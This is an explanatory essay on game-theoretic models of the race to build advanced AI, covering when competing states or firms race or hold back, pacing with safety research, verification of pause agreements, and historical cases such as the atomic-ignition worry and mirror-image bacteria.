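Experts cannot supply a reliable value for p. Grace reported in 2022 that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity. Roussel and colleagues cite a later survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. If the threshold is 10 per cent, researchers' estimates fall on both sides of it and so imply different games. The threshold also falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent if one judges ruin to be 99 times, rather than 9 times, as bad as victory is good. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

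An actor that must decide at once can use its average estimate. If it thinks p is equally likely to be 1 or 25 per cent, it should act as if p were 13 per cent, and so hold back if its rival does. But it would do better to find out which value is right first. If p is 1 per cent, racing alone is worth 9, and if p is 25 per cent, the actor can hold back and get 0. Learning p in advance is worth 4.5 on average, almost half as much as a safe victory. A race removes much of this value, because an actor that stops to investigate may lose before it has finished.

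### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, in a reaction that would spread around the world. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb stopped to investigate. The LessWrong post notes that this risk gives the decision to build a bomb the same structure as the AI race. If the probability of catastrophe had been high enough, two states deciding whether to build a bomb would have been in a Stag Hunt.

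The best-known figure comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, and published her account in 1959. Compton told her that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, later denied that there had been any such probability. The calculations had shown that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could produce it, and so could not catch fire. A 1946 technical report by Teller and two colleagues reached the same conclusion, but recommended further work because the argument was complicated and there was little experimental evidence.

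Bethe was right that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. But an official deciding whether to rely on his calculation also had to consider the chance that it contained a mistake, and in a new branch of physics that chance could easily have been more than three in a million. In 1954, scientists from the same laboratory expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of the bomb's lithium.

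If Buck reported Compton's limit correctly, it implies that ruin was about 330,000 times as bad as victory was good. The limit makes most sense for a state without an active rival. If Germany had been about to test its own bomb, an American halt would have left the atmosphere in the same danger and given Germany the victory. Compton and his colleagues feared a German bomb in 1942, but Germany had surrendered by the time of the first test in July 1945, and no other country was close. By then the United States could have held back without losing a race, but the calculation had put p at practically zero, which removed the reason to hold back.

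The risk that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere was unusually easy to assess. A few physicists could calculate it in secret without delaying the Manhattan Project, and scientists in any country would have reached the same answer. No comparable calculation exists for the risk of losing control of a superintelligent AI, so two governments can study the same evidence and still disagree about which game they are in.

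### Mirror-image bacteria

Biologists who had thought of making mirror-image bacteria have found restraint easier. Life's molecules have a handedness (proteins, for instance, consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids), and a mirror bacterium would be built from molecules of the opposite hand. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and natural predators might be unable to digest it, so it could spread unchecked and kill people, animals and plants on a vast scale. The group, some of whom had earlier been working towards mirror life, recommended that nobody create a mirror bacterium unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. The group thought its creation was at least a decade away.

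The prize for the first laboratory to succeed would be modest. Mirror-image molecules may make good drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. Suppose that winning is worth 0.1 to a laboratory instead of 10, that it loses nothing by coming second, and that a catastrophe is still worth −90. The threshold falls from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. At a risk of 1 per cent, which would give a Deadlock with the earlier payoffs, a laboratory does better to hold back if it is just 6 per cent sure that its rivals will too. And if building the organism costs more than half the value of the prize, as it surely would, a laboratory has no reason to build it even if a rival is trying to. The scientists could therefore change their colleagues' plans by publishing an argument, without a treaty or inspectors.

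The restraint has not been seriously tested, since nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet and giving up the goal means losing little. It may weaken if somebody finds a profitable use for the whole organism. The model leaves out anyone who would welcome the catastrophe. The unilateralist's curse also applies, because there are many laboratories in the world.

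## Whether one actor's restraint lowers the shared risk

In the race model with payoffs W, L and D, the probability of catastrophe is the same whether one actor races or both do. An actor that holds back while its rival races therefore gives up its chance of winning without reducing the risk. If a government could halve the danger by stopping alone, it would have a reason to stop that the model leaves out. An analyst therefore needs to know how much of the risk would remain if only one side stopped.

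### When the cost of catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws a bleak conclusion from the assumption that stopping alone changes nothing. Two states can each deploy AGI, and whichever does so first is the leader. Deployment costs the leader I. With probability π the AGI is aligned and yields a prize V, of which the follower gets a share s and the leader the rest. Otherwise it is misaligned, and each state suffers a loss of C. The expected payoffs are:

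- leader: (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)C − I
- follower: sπV − (1 − π)C

A state that expects its rival to deploy will deploy first if its payoff from leading is higher than its payoff from following. Both payoffs include the term (1 − π)C, so it cancels when they are compared. The state therefore deploys if V is greater than I / [(1 − 2s)π], however large C is.

Suppose that I is 8, π is 80 per cent, C is 100 and the winner takes everything. Each state then deploys once the prize exceeds 10, although the leader can expect a gain only if it exceeds 35. At a prize of 20, the expected payoff is −12 for leading and −20 for following. If C rises to 1,000, the payoffs become −192 and −200, so leading is still better by 8. The states still deploy once the prize exceeds 10, but the leader's break-even point rises to 260. Tan calls the range between the deployment threshold and the leader's break-even point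 the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

Unlike the size of a catastrophe, its probability affects the states' choice. A misaligned AGI yields no prize, so if π falls from 80 to 50 per cent, the states wait until the prize is worth 16. This weakens Tan's prediction that a "warning shot", a serious AI disaster short of an existential one, would do little to slow the race. Tan reasons that such a disaster would raise the states' estimates of C, which has no effect on their choice. But it might also convince them that alignment is less likely to succeed.

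#### Liability and prize-sharing

The first of Tan's two remedies is to make the deployer liable for an extra payment if its AGI is misaligned. The two states together lose 2C in a catastrophe, so in the example their combined payoff breaks even only when the prize is worth 60. An extra liability of 2C, or 200, makes a state wait until the prize reaches that value. Tan accepts that no state could put up twice the loss from global ruin, and nobody could collect the money after an extinction. Tan therefore proposes that a deployer deposit money in advance and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. A deposit smaller than 2C would still delay deployment.

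Under Tan's formula, the deployer pays only if the AGI is misaligned, whereas under the proposed scheme it would lose its deposit on any uncertified deployment. Because that loss is certain, a deposit of 40 would have the same effect in the example as a liability of 200. The smaller sum is easier to finance, but 40 per cent of the cost of a global catastrophe is still far more than any developer could deposit.

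The second remedy is to share the prize. If the follower gets 42 per cent of it, the states again wait until the prize is worth 60, and both then expect to break even. Under a liability of 2C, by contrast, a state that deploys at 60 expects to lose 20, and deploys only because it would also expect to lose 20 by following. The required share approaches one half as C grows.

But the winner would hand over the follower's share only after winning, and Tan assumes that winning brings complete dominance, so nobody could force the winner to keep its promise. The promise is least credible in the races where it is needed most, unless the two sides own the project jointly from the start.

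### What the cancellation assumes

Tan's states compare deploying with watching the rival deploy. In the earlier model, this is the comparison between P and S, where the cost of disaster dropped out. Tan leaves out the comparison between T and R, where that cost remains. According to Tan, the RAND report by Abraham and colleagues reaches a different result because its countries choose before a race has begun, while Tan's are already in one and take the rival's acceleration for granted. The two results are compatible, since racing is the best response to racing even in a Stag Hunt.

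The comparison also assumes that holding back gains no time for safety research. In Tan's model π rises with the time t spent on that research, as 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the speed of learning. Suppose that ten years of research have brought π to 80 per cent, and that a rival that no longer feared being beaten would wait longer before deploying. With a prize of 20 and C at 100, a state does better by letting its rival win if that adds at least 3.2 years of safety research. If C is 1,000, three months is enough. So C affects the decision again once restraint delays the rival, and the larger C is, the shorter the delay needs to be.

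Tan also drops the assumption that both states are equally safe. A state that thinks itself safer than its rival gains an additional C(π_self − π_rival) by deploying first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If it puts its own π at 80 per cent and its rival's at 75, and C is 100, it deploys once the prize is worth 3.75 instead of 10. If C is 1,000, it would deploy even an AGI worth nothing, to keep the rival from going first. A state that thinks itself less safe, with the two probabilities reversed, waits until the prize is worth 17 if C is 100, and 77 if C is 1,000. The prospect of a shared catastrophe therefore restrains the more careless developer, provided it knows it is more careless.

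Finally, the loss has to fall equally on leader and follower. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game in which the risk falls on the winner alone. A player can avoid it by staying half a step behind an unsafe opponent, and when the risk is high enough, deliberately losing is safer than winning. This game may describe a company that fears lawsuits or the loss of its own systems, but it does not describe extinction.

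### Two independent chances of catastrophe

Tan's game ends with the first deployment, so a second AGI can add no danger. Suppose instead that each racer brings its own chance p of catastrophe, independent of the other's. The variant that follows is an illustration, not a published model, and it changes only this one premise of the earlier race. The payoffs for racing alone (T) and restraining alone (S) stay the same. If both race, they avoid catastrophe only if both systems are safe, so:

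- both race: P = (1 − p)²(W + L)/2 + [1 − (1 − p)²]D
- gain from racing against a racer: P − S = (1 − p)[(W − L)/2 − p(|D| + (W + L)/2)]

In the earlier model this gain was (1 − p)(W − L)/2. The new term accounts for the extra danger that the second racer creates, and it contains D. With W at 10, L at −4 and D at −90, the expression in square brackets is 7 − 93p, so if p is above 7.5 per cent, an actor should hold back even when its rival races.

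| Probability of disaster per racer | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) | Restrain alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.0 | 1.1 | −4.9 | Deadlock |
| 5% | 5.0 | −6.1 | −8.3 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 9% | 1.0 | −13.0 | −11.7 | Chicken |
| 20% | −10.0 | −30.5 | −21.2 | Harmony |

When each actor is an independent source of catastrophe, the game changes from Deadlock to a Prisoner's Dilemma at a probability of catastrophe of about 1.6 per cent, where the payoff when neither actor holds back (P) falls below 0, the payoff when both do. It becomes Chicken at 7.5 per cent, where P falls below the payoff from holding back alone (S), and Harmony at 10 per cent, where the payoff from going ahead alone (T) falls below 0. At 20 per cent, an actor therefore needs no assurance about its rival before holding back. With a single shared source, the same probability gave a Stag Hunt, and an actor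 had to be 36 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Two laboratories that use similar training methods may share a hidden flaw, in which case the second system adds little to the danger from the first. When the rival's project already carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, an actor with these payoffs should hold back if its own project would add more than 6 percentage points. It would add 16 if the two projects' risks were independent. If ruin is 99 times as bad as victory is good, instead of 9 times, the threshold falls to 0.6 points. Tan's cancellation is exact only if the second project adds no risk, so when the stakes are highest, even a small addition can undermine it.

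Independent risks can also make an agreement harder to enforce. Suppose two states have agreed to hold back and one finds the other racing. If each racer adds a 9 per cent risk, the first state gets −11.7 by continuing to hold back and −13.0 by racing in reply. Its threat to resume racing is therefore not credible, and a rival that understands this can race and expect a payoff of 1. Above 10 per cent the problem disappears, because neither state wants to race.

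#### A leader that pauses alone

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, simulates a race between two countries whose AI systems can each cause a catastrophe, with the leader six months ahead. The danger each country poses depends on how capable its AI is, how fast it is advancing and how much safety research has been done. In the main version, the first country to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field ends the danger from both, for example by intervening against the other's programme. In another version, each country remains dangerous until it has finished its own development.

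In the main version, the probability of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race at full speed. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, and to 27 per cent if both pause for that long. The leader's pause achieves nearly as much as a joint one because the leader can still finish first, and does so with safer systems. But if it pauses alone for longer than 12 months, the follower overtakes it. The two countries can pause for longer if they do so together, and a joint pause of 24 months lowers the probability to 7 per cent.

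In the alternative version, the same 24-month pause leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe, because the follower does safety research at only half the leader's rate and still has to complete its own development. How much restraint helps therefore depends heavily on what the first safe AI would do about the second, which Gan assumes rather than derives.

Whether restraint lowers the shared risk also depends on its form. Ignoring the follower, a ceiling on the monthly risk from the leader's AI lowers the probability that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent. When the follower is racing, the same ceiling raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader towards the end, when its systems are most powerful, and gives the follower time to catch up with dangerous systems of its own. Limiting the leader to 5 per cent of its computing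 power for capability research from the start, with 25 per cent for safety, lowers the global probability to 41 per cent.

All these percentages follow from illustrative inputs, several of which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. They are not forecasts, but they show that a regulator who looks only at domestic risk could choose a rule that makes the world less safe.

### Keeping pace with safety research

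An AI company can adjust its speed over time rather than choose once between racing and stopping. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from zero to a maximum of one. A safety threshold, which represents what researchers and institutions can handle, advances at a fixed speed g that is below the maximum. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time. The hazard (the rate at which the disaster strikes) never falls, and may rise, as the firm gets further above the threshold.

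Each firm's profit grows at a rate of α times its own speed and shrinks at a rate of β times its rival's, where β is smaller than α. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger with an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make a full-speed race from the safety threshold exactly as unattractive as the real, rising hazard makes it. They compare a pattern in which both firms always race with one they call pacing, in which firms that are both at the safety threshold advance at speed g, and a leader may wait for the other firm to catch up.

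- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The lower boundary is the extra growth two firms gain if they both race instead of both pacing. If the hazard is smaller than this, they are better off both racing. The upper boundary is the growth one firm gives up by slowing to the speed of safety research while its rival races. If the hazard is greater than this, a leader gains from a period of safety even though the rival does not reciprocate.

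Suppose that α is 40 per cent a year, β is 30 per cent a year and safety research advances at half the firms' maximum speed. The boundaries are then 5 and 20 per cent a year. At a hazard of 10 per cent a year, both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other always to race. A higher hazard therefore deters racing in this model, first by making joint pacing possible and then by making constant racing unprofitable.

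The middle region resembles a Stag Hunt, though the firms can see and respond to each other's moves. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader on the safety threshold slows down until its rival catches up. Whether this benefits the leader depends on what the rival does next. If the rival then paces as well, both remain safe permanently. If the rival never stops racing, the leader gets only a temporary respite and loses its lead, and its expected profit is about 1.5 per cent lower than if it had raced from the start.

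#### Safety progress and patience

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth. If safety research advances at 80 per cent of maximum speed instead of half, the boundaries in the illustration fall from 5 and 20 per cent to 2 and 8 per cent. Faster safety research also makes a race less dangerous, which makes pacing harder to sustain, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect is at least as strong under their assumptions. Constant racing can still remain an equilibrium, even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms, if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold.

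Firms that discount the future heavily are more inclined to race, because the worst hazards come late in a race, when the firms are far above the threshold. If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, discounting has no effect on the boundaries.

Firms may race even when the hazard is high. If the leading firm is already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety research to catch up means a long period without growth, during which its existing systems remain dangerous. Under the pacing strategy, the firms then race. An agreement to keep pace with safety research is therefore easier to start before the firms are far ahead of that research.

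#### Comparison with Tan's model

| Premise | Tan | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|
| An actor chooses | whether to deploy before its rival | its speed at every moment |
| If it holds back, its rival | deploys at the same level of risk | may race, slow down or stop |
| Danger comes from | the first deployment | the distance between the leading firm and safety research |
| Time spent waiting | does not make the rival's AGI safer | lets safety research catch up |
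| Catastrophe costs each actor | any amount, C | its future profits |
| Effect of a worse danger | a larger C changes nothing | a higher hazard favours pacing |

The second and fourth rows account for most of the disagreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down lowers the risk at once, because only the most advanced system creates danger. Slowing down also gives safety research time to advance, and the leader's rival can respond by slowing down too. None of these effects can occur in Tan's final comparison. A laggard that slows down does not reduce the danger from a leader that continues.

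Tan's model fits a crisis in which two states each have a finished AGI and expect the other to use it within days. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits the years before that, when there is still something to gain from going slowly. The firms in it care only about profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would be more willing to go slowly. Neither model includes a third developer that could overtake the other two while they wait.

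### Detecting a breach in time

Firms can respond to each other only if they can see what the others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag before a firm's internal models become public. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead that its rival cannot later erase. Pacing fails at low hazards and holds at high hazards, regardless of the lag. At intermediate hazards, it holds only if the lag is short enough.

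With the illustrative growth rates and a discount rate of 15 per cent a year, a constant hazard of 10 per cent allows a lag of up to 3.3 years. A hazard of 6 per cent, just above the lower boundary, allows a lag of at most 8 months. Outside evaluators with access to internal models could in effect shorten the lag. However, the model assumes that a system is neither profitable nor dangerous until it is released. If an AI could cause a catastrophe while still inside the laboratory, secrecy would hide both the danger and the breach.

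Slow detection can also prevent a race from ending. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that can stop but never restart. When one firm stops, its rival learns of it only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to the danger from its rival's progress. If the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

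Perfect visibility rules out that equilibrium but doesn't remove all the harm from competition. In one example, a firm with no active rival would stop after 1.9 units of time, while two competing firms may continue for up to 3.5. The accumulated chance of disaster is about 44 per cent at 1.9 and 78 per cent at 3.5. Greater transparency can make matters worse if the firms distrust each other, because a firm that would quickly learn of its rival's stop loses less by waiting for the rival to stop first.

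#### How certain detection has to be

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out when a state would keep an agreement to restrict AI. They propose that AI chips carry a tamper-resistant processor that can prove what the chip has been used for, or block forbidden uses. Compliance by both sides is worth 1 to each state, winning a race is worth U, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. Once one state detects a breach by the other, it also abandons the agreement and a race follows. A state therefore complies if:

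U × (1 − probability of catastrophe) × (probability that the first to cheat wins) < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a state complies as long as cheating first would give it less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. Fast detection keeps this chance close to 50 per cent by letting the other side respond before the cheater has gained much of a lead.

Aarne and Petrie also say that no lead could make cheating worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 1/U, but their own condition gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U. The correct threshold is 33 per cent rather than 67 when U is 1.5, and 67 per cent rather than 33 when U is 3. In the second case, a negotiator who used their figure would trust an agreement that a state might gain by breaking. They acknowledge another weakness, that states would rather be conquered than destroyed. If losing is worth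 0.5 instead of 0, the 74 per cent limit in the example falls to 61 per cent.

They also compare two ways of using the chips. If the chips only report what they do, each side keeps computing power it can use at once when the other cheats, but the race that follows could be very sudden. If the chips block forbidden work, cheating is harder, but a state that gets around the block gains a larger advantage while its rival's chips remain blocked. In either case, inspectors need not test every chip. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one in a thousand would have a 63 per cent chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 compromised chips.

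#### Why the time to respond shrinks

In Gan's example, a pause is worth 2.5 to each country, while a secret advance is worth 3.2 if the other side fails to respond in time and 1.0 if it does. A country therefore has no reason to cheat if the chance of timely detection is at least 32 per cent. The follower needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, so at the start even inspections that take 31 months on average to find a secret programme would be enough to remove the incentive to cheat. But a cheat would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, so these inspections would give little protection against a government that miscalculates.

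The longer a pause lasts, the less time a secret programme needs to catch up, because computing power continues to grow. In Gan's example, it doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts two years into the pause would catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12, although the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. Gan finds that after 18.9 months, the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of inspection extends this limit to 31.8 months, and a verified commitment by the follower to match the leader's safety research extends it to 25.5. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the original inspection cost, even at the start.

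Detecting a breach also does nothing to deter it if the other side would not respond. In Gan's main simulation, where a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by racing. Its threat to race becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly. The game of Chicken above poses the same problem. Negotiators who face it need a response other than resuming the race.

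### The calls for pacing in 2026

AI company leaders have described their situation in terms that resemble these models. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. According to *Racing to Ruin*, he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

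In September, Amodei called for companies to develop AI capabilities more slowly so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon expressed support. In July, an open letter with more than 1,300 signatures had asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the established companies and their profits.

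These statements are weak evidence about which model is right, because companies in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or Chicken would all have reason to support joint pacing. In Tan's model, leaders could sincerely want an agreement and still race until someone changed the payoffs. In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a public call might be enough to change what each company expects of the others. If the critics are right, even companies in a Deadlock might support rules that kept new competitors out.

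A pause by one company would be more informative than a statement, because the company gives something up by pausing, but it could still be interpreted in several ways. Suppose a leading company suspends training for a month and its rivals carry on. Tan's model would explain the rivals' conduct, but so would Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which a laggard races to catch up while the leader waits. The company may have stopped because its system added to the shared danger, or because it needed to fix a security fault that threatened only its own business. If the rivals also paused, they might be reciprocating, or they might have learned of the same danger and stopped independently.

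A short pause is weak evidence that a company would let a rival draw level, since a company with a six-month lead may lose very little by stopping for a month. In the pacing equilibrium, both companies slow to the speed of safety research once the rival has drawn level. If the rival always races, the former leader resumes at full speed. Outsiders who see only released models would find out late which had happened, perhaps after one side had already built a new lead. Evaluators inside the companies, such as those from the research organisation METR (Fudenberg and Koh's example), could find out sooner.

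## How competitors divide effort between speed and safety

A company that stays in a race still has to decide how much of its staff, money and computing power to devote to safety. It can lower its chance of causing a catastrophe by testing its systems for longer, though this slows it down. Many race models omit this choice and treat the chance as fixed or as changing only with time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), firms that invest heavily in reducing risks may lose ground to less cautious competitors. Several leading AI developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence about how well these work in the long term.

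### A race decided by capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

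A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the teams' enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum μ shows how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score. If μ is 0.5, that is enough to overtake any rival that takes full precautions, but if μ is 10 it seldom helps. How careful the teams are also depends on what they know:

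- If nobody knows any team's capability, even its own, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en). A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, but makes its AI more dangerous in the one case in n where it would have won anyway.
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1). A strong team expects to win and can afford to be careful, whereas a weak team gambles.
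- If everyone knows every team's capability, the strongest team wins and chooses Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

Where a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. The last formula gives the highest safety level at which the runner-up won't try to overtake. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety level is 0.6. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.3, and its expected payoff would then also be just under 0.3. Its expected payoff from letting the leader win is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so it has no reason to try to overtake.

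The table gives the probability of disaster from these formulas for six cases.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

The percentages are high partly because a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster in this model, so comparisons between them are more informative than the percentages themselves. Risk rises with enmity and falls as capability becomes more important. When capability hardly matters, every team drops all its precautions.

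The teams would gain from an agreement to choose complete safety. In the second row, when nobody knows any capability, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, wins one time in five and gets 0.08 on average. If all five chose complete safety, each would still win one time in five but would get 0.2 on average. However, no team can be relied on to keep the agreement, because a team that cuts its safety slightly from that level gains two and a half times as much as it loses.

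Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through shared discoveries and joint projects, encouraging teams to merge, and favouring lines of research where taking risks saves little time. Their results on information also support keeping capabilities secret in some cases, though they note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

### When knowing a rival's capability is dangerous

In the table, disaster is least likely when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for them to know only their own or everyone's depends on what leads them to take risks. If each team knows only its own capability, a disaster requires a weak winner, which means every team must be weak. If teams know everyone's capability, a disaster only requires the top two to be close. As μ rises, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top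 two are close. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own once μ exceeds about 1.7.

These results assume that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to a two-state version of the model. Their parameter m, decisiveness, measures how reliably a higher score leads to victory. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 50 per cent of the time if m is 0, 65 per cent if m is 6, and 88 per cent if m is 20. The original model corresponds to an infinite m.

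More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. Suppose enmity is 1, μ is 1 and neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula then gives a probability of disaster of 50 per cent when the higher score always wins and 35 per cent when m is 6. Both states choose complete safety when m is below about 2.4.

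Luck also changes how information affects safety. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. As m falls and luck matters more, two states that know they are close gain less by cutting corners, and both quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly, and luck lets weak, careless ones win more often. Knowing nothing is at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, whatever the value of m.

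If both states' precautions count equally, instead of only the winner's, the probability of disaster in the example with an m of 6 rises from 35 to 68 per cent. Each state is tempted to free-ride because it bears the full burden of its precautions but supplies only half of the safety that its victory depends on.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use Cold War races to illustrate the effects of information. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Ignorance of the rival's weakness drove that race, whereas information about the rival's strength sped up the satellite race. Sputnik's public success in 1957 showed the United States that it was behind and led President Eisenhower to give the American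 satellite programme more priority. These cases show that information about a rival can raise or lower a state's effort. They are weaker evidence about safety, because they mostly record how fast the two sides worked and not which precautions they dropped.

Whether AI developers should reveal their progress therefore depends partly on how likely a developer with a small lead is to win, which nobody has measured. If developers agree to slow down, hiding capabilities can also conceal a breach of the agreement, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

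### The number of rivals

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams usually increase the danger. But when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, moving from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 5 to 4 per cent in the table. This happens because a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same total resources among more firms speeds up the industry and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. A firm can expect to gain from AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level, but above that level firms race even though they can expect to lose. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or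 more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical level.

A simplified version of the published model, made here for illustration, reproduces this pattern. Each firm spends a share of its resources on speed, and its chance of reaching AGI in any short period is proportional to that spending. If it gets there first, the probability of doom equals the share it spent on speed. A safe AGI gives the winner a payoff of 1 and the others 0, while doom gives every firm −1. Firms discount future payoffs at 10 per cent a year. If they spent all their combined resources on speed, one of them would reach AGI in a year on average.

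| Firms sharing the resources | Share spent on speed (and probability of doom) | Expected payoff per firm when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 27% | −0.13 |

A firm without rivals hurries only because it wants the prize sooner. A firm with rivals also hurries to win the prize before someone else does. Its own precautions matter only if it wins, and each extra rival makes winning less likely.

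The critical number of firms here is three. With five, AGI is a bad prospect for all of them, but they race anyway because, as with the states in Tan's model, withdrawing would not protect a firm from a rival's catastrophe. At the start of the race, staying in is worth −0.09 to a firm, while withdrawing is worth −0.19 if the others carry on as before. If all five stopped, each would get 0. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this may be why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in the race, since common rules would relieve the pressure on all of them.

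Suppose each firm's resources then grow tenfold, so that a firm working alone at full speed could reach AGI in one year instead of ten. The probability of doom falls from 24 to 21 per cent with two firms, doesn't change with three, and rises from 27 to 28 per cent with five. Greater resources bring AGI sooner whatever a firm does. Firms that expect to gain from AGI therefore have less reason to hurry and can spend a larger share on safety. Firms that expect to lose have less reason to go slowly to postpone the loss, because even a cautious industry will reach AGI soon.

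A limit on computing power can therefore make AGI more dangerous when there are only a few firms. In the Harris School of Public Policy's article, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and giving the rest enough support to pursue both safety and capability. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think a cautious public project could also help, as could firms that can credibly commit to going slowly, because rivals should respond by slowing down too. However, giving firms more resources also shortens the time until AGI. If governments and outside researchers would have used that time to prepare, losing it could outweigh a fall of a few percentage points in the probability of doom.

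#### Why two rivals can be the worst case

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. Each developer decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. A catastrophe occurs if anyone goes beyond an unknown limit, so the least careful developer determines the risk for everybody. If no one does, the developers compete for a prize, which those with looser restrictions are more likely to win.

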